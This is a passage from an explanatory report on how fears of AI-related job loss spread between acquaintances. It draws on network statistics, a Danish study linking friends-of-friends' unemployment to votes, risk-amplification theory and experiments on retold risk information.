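In the example, the variance is 0.75, so the formula gives 1.5 + 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The two averages are equal only if everyone has the same number of friends. In real networks, they can differ a lot. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) describes an Indian village where friends had over 40% more connections than the average household. With the spread that McCormick and colleagues estimated for Americans, the average acquaintance would know about 970 people, compared with 611 for the average person.

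The friendship paradox by itself doesn't make job losses seem more common. If layoffs are unrelated to how many people someone knows, a person's acquaintances are no more likely to have lost a job than anyone else. But a trait that is more common among well-connected people will also be more common among people's acquaintances than in the population. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020) uses wealth as an example: if richer people also have more friends, a person's friends will tend to be richer than that person.

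People who lose a job to AI may know more people than average. Zheng and colleagues found that people with a college degree, a job outside the home or a high income know more people, and many of the occupations most exposed to AI are office jobs that graduates do. If displaced workers knew 25% more people than average, the share of people who know one would rise from 26% to 31% in the example with p at 0.1% and k at 300. The real effect may be smaller, because the personal characteristics they examined together explained only 10% of the variation in network size.

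Age is another reason not to apply the Axios figure to all adults. Völker and colleagues found that younger people have larger networks, and McCormick and colleagues found that people tend to know others their own age, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old would mostly hear about different people. The fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI has also affected young adults more, but the poll asked about people whom employers had replaced, so a friend who never got an interview should not count.

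### Hearing about a layoff and being moved by it

The formula divides people into those who know someone who lost a job to AI and those who don't. It counts Ruth's brother and the woman from choir the same way, although he may be helping with Ruth's mortgage and the woman may have forgotten the story by the following week. It also counts a person who knows five displaced workers the same as a person who knows one.

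On other subjects, knowing people affected by an issue is sometimes associated with a change in opinion. *From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026) reviews 301 works that use questions about how many people respondents know. In one study that followed people over time, those with gay or lesbian acquaintances became more supportive of same-sex marriage. In another, knowing people in economic hardship was associated with a different level of trust in institutions, even after the researcher accounted for respondents' own income and education. But people partly choose whom they know, so the second finding doesn't show that acquaintances changed anyone's mind.

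The Axios poll can't show whether knowing someone who lost a job to AI turned young people against it. Seventy-one percent said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. The 27% who reported knowing such a person could nearly all be in that group or nearly all outside it.

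## How news of job losses among acquaintances changes votes

Researchers can test whether other people's job losses change someone's opinions if they know who knows whom, who lost a job and what people thought afterwards. Alt, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusing Political Concerns*, had these data for Denmark in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. They found that Danes with more newly unemployed friends of friends were more worried about their own jobs and more likely to vote for the left.

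AI did not cause these job losses. Danish unemployment had risen from about 2% in early 2008 to about 6% by the 2011 election. The center-right government had cut the maximum period of unemployment insurance from four years to two, and the left-wing parties attacked the cut. Danes who feared for their jobs therefore had an obvious reason to vote for the left.

### How the researchers mapped who knows whom

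The opinions came from a telephone survey that ran every January and February from 2010 to 2013. In total, 8,747 people gave 17,816 sets of answers. They guessed the national unemployment rate, estimated their chance of being out of work at some point that year, and said whether the government should do more for the unemployed and how they would vote.

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, linked these answers to its registers, which cover all 7.98 million people who had lived in the country since 1980. The registers don't list friendships, so the researchers inferred who knew whom from three kinds of record:

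- **Family:** parents, siblings, half-siblings and partners.
- **Coworkers:** people who had shared a workplace within the previous two years. In firms with 25 or more employees, only those with a similar level of education counted.
- **Classmates:** people in the same year group at the place where the respondent finished their education.

The median respondent had 81 first-degree ties by this definition. The definition leaves out cousins and friends from the football club, but includes classmates the respondent may not have spoken to in years. The researchers checked it by surveying 1,506 Danes in 2018. On average, people had talked in the past year with more than half of the family members and coworkers it would count as their ties, but with a smaller share of the classmates.

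To find second-degree ties, the researchers built a table with a row and a column for every person, and put a 1 wherever two people had a tie and a 0 everywhere else. If g(i, j) is the entry for persons i and j, then:

number of acquaintances that i and k share = sum over every j of g(i, j) × g(j, k)

Each term is 1 only if j knows both i and k. If the sum is at least 1 and i and k have no direct tie, they are second-degree ties. A person counted as newly unemployed if they were on the unemployment register in the November before the survey but not a year earlier. About 3% of working-age Danes met that condition each year.

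### Why friends can agree without influencing each other

Suppose a bookkeeper in Aarhus and her former classmate in Odense both vote for the left. This is weak evidence that either influenced the other. People choose friends who resemble them, so the two may have agreed before they met. They may also work in the same shrinking industry, and the same bad news could have turned each of them left without their ever discussing it. And if one did persuade the other, we still wouldn't know who persuaded whom. The economist Charles Manski called this last difficulty the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movement alone which one is causing it.

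To deal with the reflection problem, Alt and colleagues looked beyond Jonas to people like his sister Karen, who lives in Copenhagen and has never met Mette. If Mette becomes more worried after Karen loses her job, the influence can't have run the other way, because Mette's worries didn't cause Karen's job loss.

Shared bad news is harder to exclude. The researchers left out every second-degree tie who lived in the respondent's own municipality, and every one who lived in the same parish as the acquaintance connecting them. Karen counts only because she lives away from both Mette and Jonas. These rules cut the median number of second-degree ties from 7,831 to 4,364. In simplified form, the researchers then estimated:

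answer = β × (share of second-degree ties newly unemployed) + industry effect + occupation effect + education effect + parish effect + error

Each of the four effects takes a separate value every year, so if all bookkeepers became gloomier in 2011, the occupation effect accounts for it. After these adjustments, β measures how much more worried, or more left-wing, people were when more of their friends of friends had lost jobs.

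The same steps reduce the problem of resemblance, because Mette chose Jonas as a friend but did not choose Karen. They don't remove it, since her friends' friends still tend to be like her. As a test, the researchers replaced each respondent's real acquaintances with strangers who lived in the same municipalities and worked in the same broad industries. If resemblance or shared conditions explained the results, job losses among the strangers' acquaintances should have seemed to matter too, but they had no detectable effect on beliefs about unemployment.

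The result for voting was less reassuring, because more job losses around the strangers went with significantly less support for the left, when a clean test would have shown no relationship. Alt and colleagues pointed out that this runs in the opposite direction to their main finding, so it can't explain that finding. But it suggests that something besides news from acquaintances affects the voting estimates, or that they are less precise than they look.

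Studying second-degree ties also helps to separate the effect of information from that of social pressure. Jonas could press Mette to vote as he does, and if he lost his job, she might vote for the left out of sympathy. Mette doesn't know Karen, so Karen's job loss could probably affect Mette only if she heard about it or about what Jonas thought of it.

### What changed when friends of friends lost their jobs

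The table shows how respondents' answers differed when the share of newly unemployed people among their second-degree ties was three percentage points higher. That is about the gap between the quarter of respondents with the lowest share, which averaged 1%, and the quarter with the highest, which averaged about 4%.

| Answer | Average | Difference with 3 points more job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at the current national unemployment rate | 8.5% | +0.7 points |
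| Expected national rate in the coming year | 7.6% | +0.8 points |
| Own chance of a period without a job | 17.4% | +2.2 points |
| Wants more support for the unemployed | 32% | +2.0 points |
| Intends to vote for a left-wing party | 44% | +2.3 points |
| Voted for a left-wing party in 2011 | 50% | +3.7 points |

Alt and colleagues summarized the last two rows as a rise of about three points in left-wing voting. The margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the 2011 vote runs from 0.3 to about 7 points, and the result for unemployment support is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers found no clear effect on whether people thought the government should do more for the poor.

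The differences are much larger for people who lose their own jobs. Newly unemployed respondents rated their risk of a period without work 31 points higher than others did, 14 times the difference in the table. They were also about eight points more likely to have voted for the left in 2011, only about twice the difference in the table. It is surprising that other people's job losses would have half as much effect on a vote as losing one's own job, which is a reason to treat the voting estimate with some caution.

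The researchers suggested that effects of this size could account for the left's very narrow victory in 2011. Their data can't establish this, because they compared people with one another in the same year, which doesn't show how the whole country would have voted if unemployment had stayed at 2%.

### How well the results hold up

When the researchers accounted for each person's answers in an earlier survey, the effect on estimates of the national unemployment rate hardly changed, but the effect on vote intention disappeared. The effect on people's perceptions of their own risk fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant.

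Alt and colleagues explained that someone with thousands of second-degree ties will see about the same share of them lose jobs each year, so controlling for earlier answers leaves little change from which to detect an effect. That is reasonable, but it means the main result comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Danes whose friends of friends often lose jobs may have voted for the left for years, for reasons the adjustments miss.

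The effect on vote intention also nearly vanished when the researchers dropped all second-degree ties in the respondent's own region (Denmark has five). The effect on perceived personal risk shrank but remained significant. This check is hard to interpret because news from distant regions is also the least likely to reach the respondent. One would expect a smaller effect whether the original estimate reflected real influence or shared regional conditions.

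Before any adjustments, people with more job losses among their second-degree ties were more likely to lose their own jobs, but after all the adjustments there was no detectable difference. This supports the study's design, because it suggests that the adjustments removed most of the risks that respondents shared with their friends of friends. Mette's extra worry was still reasonable, because she can't adjust for industry, parish and education in her head, and without those adjustments, job losses among friends of friends do signal a higher risk of losing her own job.

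### Close ties and distant ones

A first-degree tie's job loss had a much larger effect on people's own worries and votes than a second-degree tie's, though it takes a calculation to see it. A one-point rise in the share of first-degree ties who were newly unemployed raised people's perceived risk by 0.21 points, compared with 0.74 points for second-degree ties. But the average respondent in these comparisons had 186 first-degree ties and 4,487 second-degree ties, so one percent is about two people in the first group and 45 in the second. For a single job loss:

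- one first-degree tie: 0.205 ÷ 186, or a rise of about 0.11 points in perceived risk
- one second-degree tie: 0.743 ÷ 4,487, or a rise of about 0.017 points

An acquaintance's job loss had between six and seven times as much effect as that of an acquaintance's acquaintance. For support for the unemployed and for left-wing voting, the ratio was between four and eight. Some of the difference may arise because news of a job loss doesn't always reach more distant contacts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because beliefs about national unemployment changed by roughly the same amount whether an acquaintance or an acquaintance's acquaintance lost a job. Alt and colleagues suggested that people resemble their direct acquaintances more, which makes an acquaintance's job loss a better guide to their own risk.

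Second-degree ties can still matter more in total than first-degree ties, because there are 24 times as many of them. If 3% of people in each group lost their jobs, the losses among second-degree ties would raise perceived risk by 2.2 points, and those among first-degree ties by 0.6. When the insurer lets Ruth go, her brother will worry more than any one of his colleagues, but the colleagues' combined worry can be greater because there are many of them.

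The researchers did not observe any of the conversations. In their 2018 survey, 9% of Danes said they never started a discussion after someone they knew became unemployed. Many said they told others about the event, or talked about the risk of unemployment and about insurance. Fewer said they talked about the need for left-wing politicians. Jonas may tell Mette that Karen has lost her job, or he may never mention Karen and sound gloomier about the economy. He may change the story, or tell Mette when Karen is let go but not when she finds another job. The researchers can't tell from the registers which of these happened.

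### Whose jobs the voters had in mind

Alt and colleagues concluded that the news changed votes mainly by making people worry about themselves. Their main evidence is that Danes responded differently depending on what share of their second-degree ties worked in their own industry or occupation. That share averaged 43%. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-point rise in job losses for someone whose second-degree ties all did different work and for someone whose ties all did similar work, though few people are at either extreme.

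| Answer | All in different work | All in similar work | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at the national unemployment rate | +0.2 | +0.3 | None |
| Own chance of a period without a job | +0.3 | +2.0 | Weak |
| Wants more support for the unemployed | −0.1 | +2.7 | Clear |
| Intends to vote for a left-wing party | +0.6 | +1.1 | None |
| Voted for a left-wing party in 2011 | +0.4 | +3.4 | Suggestive, but not significant |

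When Danes estimated national unemployment, they rightly gave acquaintances' job losses equal weight whatever the occupation. But only losses in occupations close to their own seemed to affect whether they thought the unemployed needed more support. If a bookkeeper wanted better unemployment insurance out of concern for the country, an acquaintance's occupation should not matter to her. It would matter if she were an egotropic voter, one who votes according to her own economic prospects, because another bookkeeper's job loss is a better sign of those prospects than a welder's.

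The researchers also tested whether news of job losses reduced support for the governing parties, as it should if voters are sociotropic, meaning that they judge the government by the national economy. The center-right governed during the first two surveys and the center-left during the last two, so the researchers could distinguish a swing to the left from a swing against the government. News of job losses had no significant effect on support for governing parties, but the estimate was slightly negative and too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of support.

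The egotropic reading is therefore well supported for insurance and less so for votes. Even for insurance the evidence has a gap, because the researchers measured how many of a person's second-degree ties did similar work, not how many of the newly unemployed ties had done similar work. People whose wider circle is mostly in their own industry may be more sensitive to unemployment for other reasons, such as having fewer contacts who could help them find a different kind of job.

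Information about the national economy can also lead people to judge the government. *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters* (Alt, Lassen and Marshall, 2015) reports an earlier experiment by three members of the same team, in which Danes received a forecast of national unemployment from the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. When a forecast lowered people's expectation of unemployment by one percentage point, they became 3.5 points more likely to say they would vote for the governing coalition, but their views on unemployment insurance did not change. Only people who already knew roughly what the unemployment rate was changed how they intended to vote. News through acquaintances, by contrast, seems to have made Danes think about their own jobs. These Danish results don't show whether Americans judge AI by their own risk or by the country's.

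### Friends' house prices and neighbors' jobs

People also draw conclusions about their own situation from friends whose circumstances have little to do with it. In *The Economic Effects of Social Networks*, Bailey, Cao and colleagues (2018) combined Facebook friendships with records of home sales in Los Angeles County to test whether people would buy property because house prices had risen where their friends lived, even on the other side of the country.

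Renters whose friends lived in counties where house prices had risen by five percentage points more between 2008 and 2010 were three percentage points more likely to own a home by 2012, compared with a usual rate of 18%. People whose friends had seen larger price rises also paid more for the same house. The researchers relied on friends in distant housing markets to make sure that the buyer and the friends had not simply lived through the same local boom. Alt and colleagues left out neighbors for the same reason.

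Unlike the Danish study, the housing study could compare some of the same people at two different times. People who bought homes twice paid more when prices had recently risen faster where their friends lived. Because their friends and lasting characteristics were the same both times, fixed differences between people can't explain the result. In a survey of 1,242 Facebook users in Los Angeles, those whose friends had seen larger price rises were more likely to call local property a good investment, and the link was stronger among people who often discussed the subject with friends.

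Buyers responded to friends' house prices just as much when those prices had no value for predicting prices in Los Angeles, so Bailey and colleagues concluded that purely rational learning was unlikely to be the explanation. Someone who hears of a layoff in a distant company may likewise take it too seriously. Expectations, like experiences, can spread between people. *The Expectations of Others* (2024) found that people expect higher inflation when others in their social network do, particularly others who are like them.

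Unemployment nearby may sometimes affect people's views without any conversation. Bisgaard, Dinesen and Sønderskov (2016), in *Reconsidering the Neighborhood Effect*, used Danish registers to count the unemployed people living within 80 meters of each survey respondent. People with more unemployed neighbors were less satisfied with the national economy, even among residents of the same municipality. The effect was small. Satisfaction was about three points lower on a 100-point scale on a street where 44% were unemployed than on a street with no unemployment. Some of that difference may reflect who chooses to live on which street.

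It would be hard to notice that AI had displaced these neighbors. A man at home on a weekday morning may look unemployed, but nobody can see that software does his old job.

### What the Danish evidence implies about AI

If Americans respond as Danes did, a story about someone losing work to AI should matter most to people in the same line of work. Claims processors who hear about Ruth would probably worry about their own jobs, while roofers would probably only raise their estimate of how many people AI is displacing. That could help explain why many more people expect AI to reduce jobs in general than fear for their own.

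The Danish effects are much too small to explain how afraid American workers are. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for cuts equal to about 0.1% of payroll jobs. If none of those losses would have happened otherwise, and people responded to them at the Danish rate, the average worker's estimate of their own risk of job loss would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Using the 3% of workers who told Dixon that they had lost a job to AI since 2023, or a little under 1% a year, the rise would still be less than one point. Even the workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey who didn't use AI on the job put their two-year risk at 18%.

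US layoffs were low in 2026, so Americans' friends of friends were not losing jobs at an unusual rate, and the number of job losses alone gave people no new reason to worry. If acquaintances are spreading the fear, it must be through what they say caused the losses, which is plausible. If Karen lost her job because her employer lost a contract, Mette's job is no less safe than before. But if Karen says that software now does her bookkeeping, every bookkeeper in Denmark has a reason to worry, and one such story could spread as much fear as many ordinary layoffs. The Danish study can't test this, because the registers record that a person became unemployed but not why, or what the person told others.

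News of job losses can help either the left or the right. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) used about 85,000 of the notices that larger US employers must file before mass layoffs to compare counties that had large layoffs with similar counties in the same state. In the counties with large layoffs, the gap between Democratic and Republican votes, measured as a share of all citizens of voting age, moved half a percentage point toward the Democrats. This was mostly because fewer people voted Republican, and survey data suggested that some voters had stayed home rather than switched sides. The paper also cites earlier work in Sweden, which found that layoff notices moved votes to the right.

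The American effect persisted when Hernandez Martinez and colleagues accounted for the jobs the counties actually lost, so the announcements themselves seem to have mattered. The effect did not extend to neighboring counties, whereas the Danish news seemed to spread between towns. County totals also combine the laid-off workers with their friends and everyone who read about the layoffs, so they can't show how much of the effect came from acquaintances.

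The Danish case differs most from the AI debate in what people wanted. Danes who heard of more job losses wanted compensation, in the form of better support for the unemployed, and they turned to parties that promised to defend that support. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to limit a technology, and the job losses they heard about came from a financial crisis. Self-interest could lead a worried American to want either compensation or limits on AI. Unemployment pay would help Ruth after she lost her job, but she might have kept the job if the insurer had been unable to buy the software.

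## How people's sense of a risk changes as they pass it on

The Danish registers show that Karen lost her job, but nobody recorded what Jonas told Mette about it. Psychologists have studied this kind of retelling in the laboratory by having people pass on information about a danger and recording every version. People dropped most of the facts, and they dropped reassuring facts faster than alarming ones.

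### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

In the 1980s, risk analysts struggled to explain why accidents that hurt few people sometimes caused enormous public alarm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed a framework for studying the problem. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power.

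The framework borrows its terms from communications theory. An event produces signals, and "stations" receive them, alter them and send them on. A station can be a scientist, a newspaper, a public agency, an activist group or a friend. If the event is Ruth's layoff, her brother is a station. He filters what she tells him, perhaps remembering the software and forgetting that the insurer had lost a client. He decides what the story means, attaches values to it ("that's no way to treat people") and compares his view with his friends'. He may then act on it, perhaps by looking for a safer job. He can change the story both when he takes it in and when he retells it.

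Kasperson and colleagues expected a risk to seem larger when people hear a lot about it, when experts argue about it, when someone dramatizes it or when it brings powerful images to mind. The response also depends on an event's signal value, their term for what people think it indicates about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that worse accidents will follow. A layoff blamed on new software may likewise lead people to expect many more.

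Alarm then has its own effects, which Kasperson and colleagues called secondary impacts. They include lost sales, political pressure, new regulation and distrust of institutions, and they can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

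Fear of AI may already have a secondary effect of this kind. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes an experiment in which some participants read that AI would replace workers and others read that it would create jobs. Although nobody lost a job in the experiment, those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions.

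The same stations can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues gave radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious dangers that people took too lightly. Some of this attenuation is necessary, because nobody could worry about every danger at once, but it can also do harm. When a disaster was coming in the network game described in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false signals of safety spread further than true warnings at first, but the warnings spread further in later rounds.

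Managers may reduce workers' fear of AI. Makridis reported in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that employees who used AI more were more anxious about losing their jobs, except where management practices were well structured. One possible reason is that good managers explain what the software is for. Well-run companies may also have less need to cut staff, in which case their workers are calmer because their jobs are safer.

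### What amplification is measured against

The main objection to the framework is that "amplification" seems to imply that the public exaggerates a true risk, when for many risks nobody knows the true size. Kasperson and colleagues denied that "true" and socially "distorted" risk were separate things. They argued that a strong public reaction can correct experts who have counted deaths and overlooked other harms. But if there is no true risk, it is unclear what the public's perception should be compared with. In practice, they compared it with the judgment of technical experts.

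That comparison works for beliefs about the jobs AI has already taken, but the dispute is largely about future job losses, for which experts have no agreed figure. If a woman's forecast of the share of jobs AI will take rises from 5% to 15% after a month of talking to her friends, her perception of the risk has grown, but nobody can yet tell whether it has become less accurate.

The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any public reaction can count as either amplification or attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which risks would cause an outcry. However, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification had substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects and varied systematically with the type of risk and event.

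Laboratory experiments avoid part of the problem because researchers know exactly what the first person in the chain read. They can measure how much the last person's message differs from it without knowing how dangerous the thing really is.

### What survives ten conversations

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people in Germany talk about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical that almost none of them had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and suspected harms, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. The researchers analyzed up to ten people in each of the 15 chains.

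The conversations contained 61 separate pieces of information. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the next conversation and three lasted to the end, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven new ones, two of which survived. The chains also came to focus on different topics, with one concentrating on breast-feeding and another on protests by Greenpeace.

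Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. In curves fitted to the data, about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the tenth person, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. Speakers who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was only 0.25.

Moussaïd and colleagues described the effect on listeners with a simple rule:

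new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of the message − old concern)

Here s measures the message's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (the listener adopts its view completely). Its estimated value is 0.45. If a listener's concern is 40 on a 100-point scale and 80% of the positive and negative statements she hears are negative, her concern rises to 40 + 0.45 × (80 − 40), or 58.

The researchers then simulated longer chains in which speakers slanted the message toward their own opinions. After 50 retellings, even a message that had started out neutral was usually very alarming or very reassuring. Among like-minded people, a message that at first contradicted their opinion could end up strengthening it.

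The real chains provide weaker evidence that fear grew than that messages became more negative. People's final levels of concern varied widely because their initial attitudes differed. The researchers also had to measure "old concern" indirectly, by asking about chemicals in food and cosmetics, because people knew nothing about triclosan.

The starting articles may not have been neutral either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly adapted version of the same task, in which 146 people each read articles about triclosan and wrote a message to someone else. In those articles, 36% of statements were negative, 9% positive and the rest neutral. If the earlier articles also leaned negative, much of the alarm in the chains was there from the start.

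In the same study, readers in the control group mostly cut neutral material in the first retelling and did not make the rest more negative. Their messages were 43% negative and 13% positive. Leaving out neutral statements, about 77% were negative, slightly less than the 80% in the articles. Another group was put under stress before reading by having to speak in public and do mental arithmetic. Their concern rose by 11 points, compared with 23 in the control group, so stress doesn't always make people more receptive to bad news.

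### Showing people the original facts again

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, started their chains with balanced articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties. In seven chains, people wrote to each other about nuclear energy, and in seven others they wrote about food additives. The researchers chose these topics to compare a risk that people dread, because it seems catastrophic and beyond their control, with a milder one.

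Each chain had eight positions and split into two branches at the sixth. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also read the original articles. This tested whether balanced information could undo any slant the story had picked up.

Messages were more accurate in the branch that saw the articles, where statements became distorted at a rate of 20%, compared with 61% in the other branch. People who saw the articles also added more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still significantly more negative than those of the first people, who had read the same articles without anyone else's opinion. Jagiello and Hills suggested that people who had already read a peer's gloomy account used the articles to confirm it and disregarded the positive side.

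The messages of people who saw the articles again did not differ significantly in tone from those of people who didn't, but each group had only seven people, and a test that small could easily miss a useful effect.

The evidence on dread is also mixed. Of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy, 74% were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. However, the difference between these two trends was not significant when tested directly. Readers' sense of risk rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between topics. It rose less among people who already knew more about the subject.

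Losing a job to software is involuntary and may feel uncontrollable, but it doesn't kill anyone, so it is hard to say which of the two topics it resembles more. The drift toward bad news seems to extend beyond health hazards. Penn Today reported on experiments by Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and her colleagues, in which news stories were passed along a chain of people who each summarized them. As the stories moved further from the source, the summaries included more interpretation and became more negative.

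### Averaging friends' beliefs

In a chain, each person hears from one other. In life, people hear from several, and the simplest model of this is that they take a weighted average:

new belief = own belief × weight on oneself + each friend's belief × weight on that friend

The weights add up to 1. Moussaïd and colleagues used the simplest case, with a weight of 0.55 on one's own view and 0.45 on the message.

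Ana, from the earlier example, is friends with Ben, Cara and Dev, who don't know each other. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will eliminate many jobs in their industry, and the others think the chance is 20%. Each gives half the weight to their own belief and half to the average of their friends' beliefs. After one round of conversations, all four put the chance at 40%. Their average has risen from 30% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new, because Ana was the only person the other three listened to. If Ben had been the worried one instead, the group would eventually have settled at about 27%.

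Averaging can therefore raise or lower a group's fear, depending on whether its best-connected members are more worried than the rest. But it cannot make anyone more afraid than the most worried person was at the start. Fear can rise beyond that only if something else happens, such as speakers slanting the message or listeners mistaking one event for several.

People who are close to each other tend to see risks alike. In *A Social Network Contagion Theory of Risk Perception*, Scherer and Cho (2003) objected that most research treated people as if they formed their perceptions alone, which can't explain why perceptions differ between communities. They looked for an explanation in the ties between people. Moussaïd and colleagues cited their study as evidence that social closeness influences how people see a risk. Muter, Gore and Riley (2013), in *Social Contagion of Risk Perceptions in Environmental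 Management Networks*, applied the theory to a dispute about managing cormorants around the Great Lakes. As in Denmark, people may see risks alike partly because they befriend others like themselves.

### One layoff counted as three

Nora, a claims processor at another insurer, thinks there is a 20% chance that companies like hers are replacing many workers with AI. Then a friend tells her that someone at an insurance company has just lost a job to software. Suppose Nora is twice as likely to hear such a story if many companies are doing this as she is if few are. Her odds were 1 to 4, and the story doubles them to 2 to 4, so she now puts the chance at 33%.

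Over the next week, two more friends tell Nora about someone who lost an insurance job to software. If these were three separate layoffs, she should double the odds three times, to 8 to 4, or 67%. But all three friends are talking about Ruth, so the right answer is still 33%, and Nora's estimate of 67% is twice as high as it should be.

Economists call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Nora could avoid it by asking each friend who lost the job and where, but her friends may not know, because people lose details like names and places when they retell a story. By the time the story reaches her, one friend may describe a woman in Ohio, another a team in Cleveland and the third "an insurance company, I think, or a bank", so that one event looks like three.

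Repetition does have some value. If each friend had spoken to Ruth separately, Nora could be more confident that the layoff happened and that the manager blamed AI, but she would still know of only one layoff. Kasperson and colleagues observed that people tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. That is sensible when the sources are independent, but listeners usually find it hard to tell whether they are.

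### When it takes more than one friend

News can spread through a single contact. Nora needs only one person to tell her about Ruth, so the news can travel far through weak ties, such as the woman who sees Ruth at choir. Actions such as signing a petition may spread only when several contacts reinforce each other. Nora may hear of a petition against the software from one colleague but sign it only after three colleagues have.

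Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, show how unpredictable this second kind of spread can be. Suppose ten claims processors work in one office. The first will sign the petition even if nobody else does, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten sign. Now suppose the second person needs to see two signatures instead of one. The first person signs and nobody follows. The two offices hold almost identical opinions, but one produces ten signatures and the other produces one, so the number of people who act is a poor measure of how many are worried.

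This kind of spread happens easily in close-knit groups, because people who share many friends are likely to hear from several of them. Double counting is also most likely in these groups, because those friends have probably all heard the same story. Nora may reach her threshold of three because three friends each told her about Ruth's layoff.

### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that this habit can combine with social influence to make a belief reinforce itself. As more people express the belief, examples come to mind more easily and it seems more plausible to others.

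People may go along with a claim about a risk for two reasons. Suppose several office workers in a town have lost their jobs and nobody is sure why. The first two residents to discuss it blame AI. A third suspects high interest rates but isn't confident, so she accepts their explanation. A fourth now sees three people in agreement, although the third has added no information. When people rely on what others seem to believe in this way, it is called an informational cascade. A fifth resident doesn't believe the explanation but says nothing, because he doesn't want to seem heartless in front of people who were laid off. Conforming for approval in this way is called a reputational cascade.

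A cascade usually begins with a striking event, and some people try to start one on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein called these people "availability entrepreneurs" and noted that they could be activists, businesses, journalists or officials, with selfish or generous motives. A union that wants limits on AI and a company that wants to sell it could both benefit from a vivid story about a replaced worker.

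Kuran and Sunstein thought joining a cascade could be rational, since someone who knows little can learn from others. They also thought such campaigns could do good by drawing attention to problems the public had long ignored. But they worried about costly mistakes, and proposed insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people an accessible database of scientific findings. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticized Sunstein's approach to risk, arguing that decisions about regulation also endorse one contested vision of society over another. By that argument, someone who objects to AI doing human work may not be making a factual mistake that a database could correct.

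A post by the technology investor Matt Shumer, warning about AI replacing lawyers and other professionals, may have triggered a cascade. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important — the evidence*, reported that the post had been seen more than 80 million times on the social network X within about a week. But the number of views doesn't show how many people were persuaded, and one person can account for several views. To show that a cascade occurred, researchers would need to know that people adopted the belief because others seemed to hold it, and not because they found Shumer's argument convincing.

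### Evidence on fear of AI

No one in these experiments passed on a story about AI, so applying their results to job losses from AI is an inference. Studies of AI have tested some of the steps separately.

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* comes closest to testing how people's sense of a risk changes as they pass it on. In a randomized experiment with 314 people, those who read accounts of AI taking control from humans became more anxious about AI replacing them at work. They had not lost jobs themselves, so second-hand accounts alone can raise this fear. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was. But the accounts came from researchers, and the participants did not pass them on, so the experiment can't show whether the fear would have grown or faded as people retold them.

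The University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing of Risk Information* describes a 2022 study in which people read a story about AI's economic effects. Those who perceived more economic risk were more willing to share it. If they do, the stories in circulation will come disproportionately from people who are already worried.

Online posts show people turning to one another for confirmation. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found users of AI chatbots urging others to "check the discussion" and combining separate worries into larger ones, such as the loss of reliable history and the disappearance of ordinary websites. These posts were about chatbots in general, and they don't show whether readers became more afraid.

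Sharing a post also differs from retelling a story. A person in a chain has to remember the story and put it into her own words, whereas someone online can pass on the original with one click. *From Storytelling to Facebook* tested the two separately for this reason. If people online choose to share alarming posts, those posts may outnumber reassuring ones even though the facts may stay intact.

Warnings about AI don't always have much effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, and did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. A date in a forecast may be less persuasive than a friend's account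 of losing her job. Researchers could test this by passing two versions of Ruth's story along chains of people, one in which her manager blames the software and one in which he blames the lost client.

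## What news coverage and company announcements add

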